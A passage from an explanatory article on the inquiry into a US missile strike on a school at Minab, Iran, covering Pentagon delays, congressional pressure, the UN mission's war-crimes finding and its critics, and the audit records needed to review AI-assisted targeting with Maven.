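The military opened a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command who has not been publicly named. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which retells a July CNN report, says the general's findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

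A separate intelligence review had not started by early July. The American military assesses the damage from a strike in three phases. In the first two, which were finished within a week, staff check basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. These checks cannot reveal an error like the one at Minab, because the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review everything known about the strike, including satellite images. CNN's sources said commanders almost always order this phase immediately after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it for Minab.

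CNN's anonymous sources disagreed about the reason. One said that the agency's review could not run alongside the general's independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. The first reason makes sense for March and April but is weaker for the months after the general delivered the findings, unless the investigation was still open, as the Pentagon maintains.

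Central Command also gave only a few officers access to the investigation's interviews, although commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the lessons to check their own target lists.

Public statements added to the confusion about the Iran school strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. But the satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base for years. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us," although the military's initial inquiry had already found that American forces were likely responsible.

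In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said the investigation had been almost complete for several months, according to the version of the story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru, a Russian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether the military has disciplined anyone.

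### What Congress has tried

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth another letter in October. Mark Esper, defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

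The annual defence bill could turn these requests into a legal duty. A provision in the House committee's version, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin while officials describe the investigation as ongoing, even if little work remains. The provision would not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

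The Senate's draft goes further and would compel the release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators from the two chambers are still working on a final text. A fixed deadline would be harder to evade than one counted from the end of the investigation, and Congress could require an interim report if the investigators had not finished by then.

Some members of Congress sought to hold Hegseth responsible, rather than the officers who approved the target. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment that accused Hegseth of dismantling the system for protecting civilians and cited Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. The House voted 211 to 204 on 10 November to send the articles to committee, which in effect ended the attempt. Most of the articles concerned other matters, such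 as the legality of the war and attacks on suspected drug boats, so the vote was hardly a judgment on Minab. Democrats have promised vigorous investigations of Hegseth's department when they take over the House in January, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026).

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September, before the Pentagon published a conclusion, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects at Minab. The mission is a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022.

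The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, which ruled out a stray missile or accidental damage from the attack on the base next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It found that the building was clearly identifiable as civilian, with no evidence of military use. It judged that the United States' failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the country was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly.

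Reuters first reported that, according to the mission, the Americans had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The corrected story by Le Poidevin (2026) removes the reference to the commander and instead mentions the site's proximity to the Guard's naval complex. This matters because an outdated database entry would not explain a strike on a visiting commander.

The mission made a similar finding about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In their statements, they mostly attacked the Human Rights Council, which the Trump administration has left, and did not explain what had happened at the school.

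"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The report is not legally binding and cannot convict anyone, though it could help prosecutors later. Lawyers outside the government have also criticised it. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the report's legal reasoning in its title, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

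One legal difficulty is deciding which crime to charge. An attack is usually considered indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective. At Minab the attackers aimed precisely at one building, which their file listed as military. A defender of the mission could argue that attackers who have not checked what a building is have not really directed the attack at a military objective. This argument is partly persuasive, but if courts accepted it too readily, almost any attack on a badly checked target would count as indiscriminate. The finding also depends on recklessness being enough for a war crime, which courts dispute.

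A harder factual question is whose awareness of the risk the mission had in mind. Reviewers reportedly had high confidence in the Minab file, and someone who feels sure is not knowingly taking a risk. Senior commanders may have known of the risk. CNN's sources said the commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, the only people who knew of the risk may never have examined the school's file. The mission attributed recklessness to the United States as a whole, which avoids this problem for a finding about the state but would not at an individual's trial.

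### What an inquiry would need to know

A signed approval shows who accepted a target, but not what information that person had. Suppose two analysts each approve the same school as a target. One had a recent photograph of its playground on screen for four minutes, and the other saw only the words "Guard facility". Their signed approvals would look the same. An inquiry could establish that only the first analyst had overlooked visible evidence only if the system had saved what it displayed.

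| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| What the screen showed, with the date of each source | Whether the reviewer could have seen the mistake |
| How long the file was open and which items the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer looked |
| Which checks the software ran and which alerts it raised | Whether no alert meant no problem or no check |
| How often each reviewer refused | Whether the habit belonged to one person or to the whole unit |
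| Software version, input data, threshold and orders | Whether engineers or commanders had caused the problem earlier |

Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes could trace the altitude mistake to the crew rather than the radar because Aegis had saved its data.

Logs need to record whether the software checked for a problem, as well as any alerts it issued. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old data. A log of alerts alone would presumably show none for Minab, whether Maven checked the dates and found nothing or never checked dates at all. If it checked and found nothing, the software failed at its task, but if it never checked dates, the fault lies with whoever let the staff believe it did.

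Refusal rates can show whether a problem lies with one reviewer or with the whole unit. Suppose a unit's reviewers refuse 10% of recommendations on average, but one has approved the last 100 in a row. If that reviewer had similar files to everyone else and refused at the usual rate, the chance of such a run would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An investigator would have good reason to question that person's work. If every reviewer in the unit had approved their last 100, dismissing one would achieve little, and the investigator should look at the orders, the workload and the information on the screen.

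Such records can show how long a file was open, but not whether the reviewer was reading it. Reviewers who know about the log may also leave files open to look careful. And an army that records every click by an analyst but not the order that set the pace of review will find it easiest to blame the analyst, which is the danger Elish described. The log therefore has to include the commander's decisions too.

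### Does the Pentagon keep such records?

Staff documented every step of the Minab approval, but the public does not know whether Maven also saves what was on each reviewer's screen, how long each reviewer spent, and any refusals.

Military Times reports on a 16 September hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA testified that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He wanted it to collect data during operations and review afterwards whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets correctly.

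Even good records may not show why a system recommended a target. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs, and that complex systems can be hard to audit afterward. An army can reduce this problem by keeping the exact software version and input data, so that investigators can rerun the recommendation and change one input at a time. For example, they could test whether a man would still have passed the threshold without one phone call. This would show which data the result depended on, but not whether the data were true.

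The Pentagon has also lost some of its ability to collect information about civilian harm. In May, its inspector general published a review of how the department was carrying out its 2022 plan to reduce that harm. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The loss of the platform does not show that Maven lacks logs of approvals, but such logs have little value for measuring errors unless someone also finds out who died and matches the deaths to the approvals.

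Decisions not to fire are even easier to lose track of. The hearing began with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, but Ellison saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. To learn how many such mistakes its reviewers prevent, an army would have to record their refusals and check a sample of them.

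Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties, required by law under Section 1057, include information about AI's involvement. The Pentagon does not currently have to disclose in the report whether AI contributed to an incident. Her proposal would be an improvement, but a yes or no would reveal very little in a war like the one in Iran, where Maven reportedly played a part in almost all American strikes. A useful entry would include what the software contributed to the target, what the reviewer could see, and how many other recommendations that reviewer had refused.
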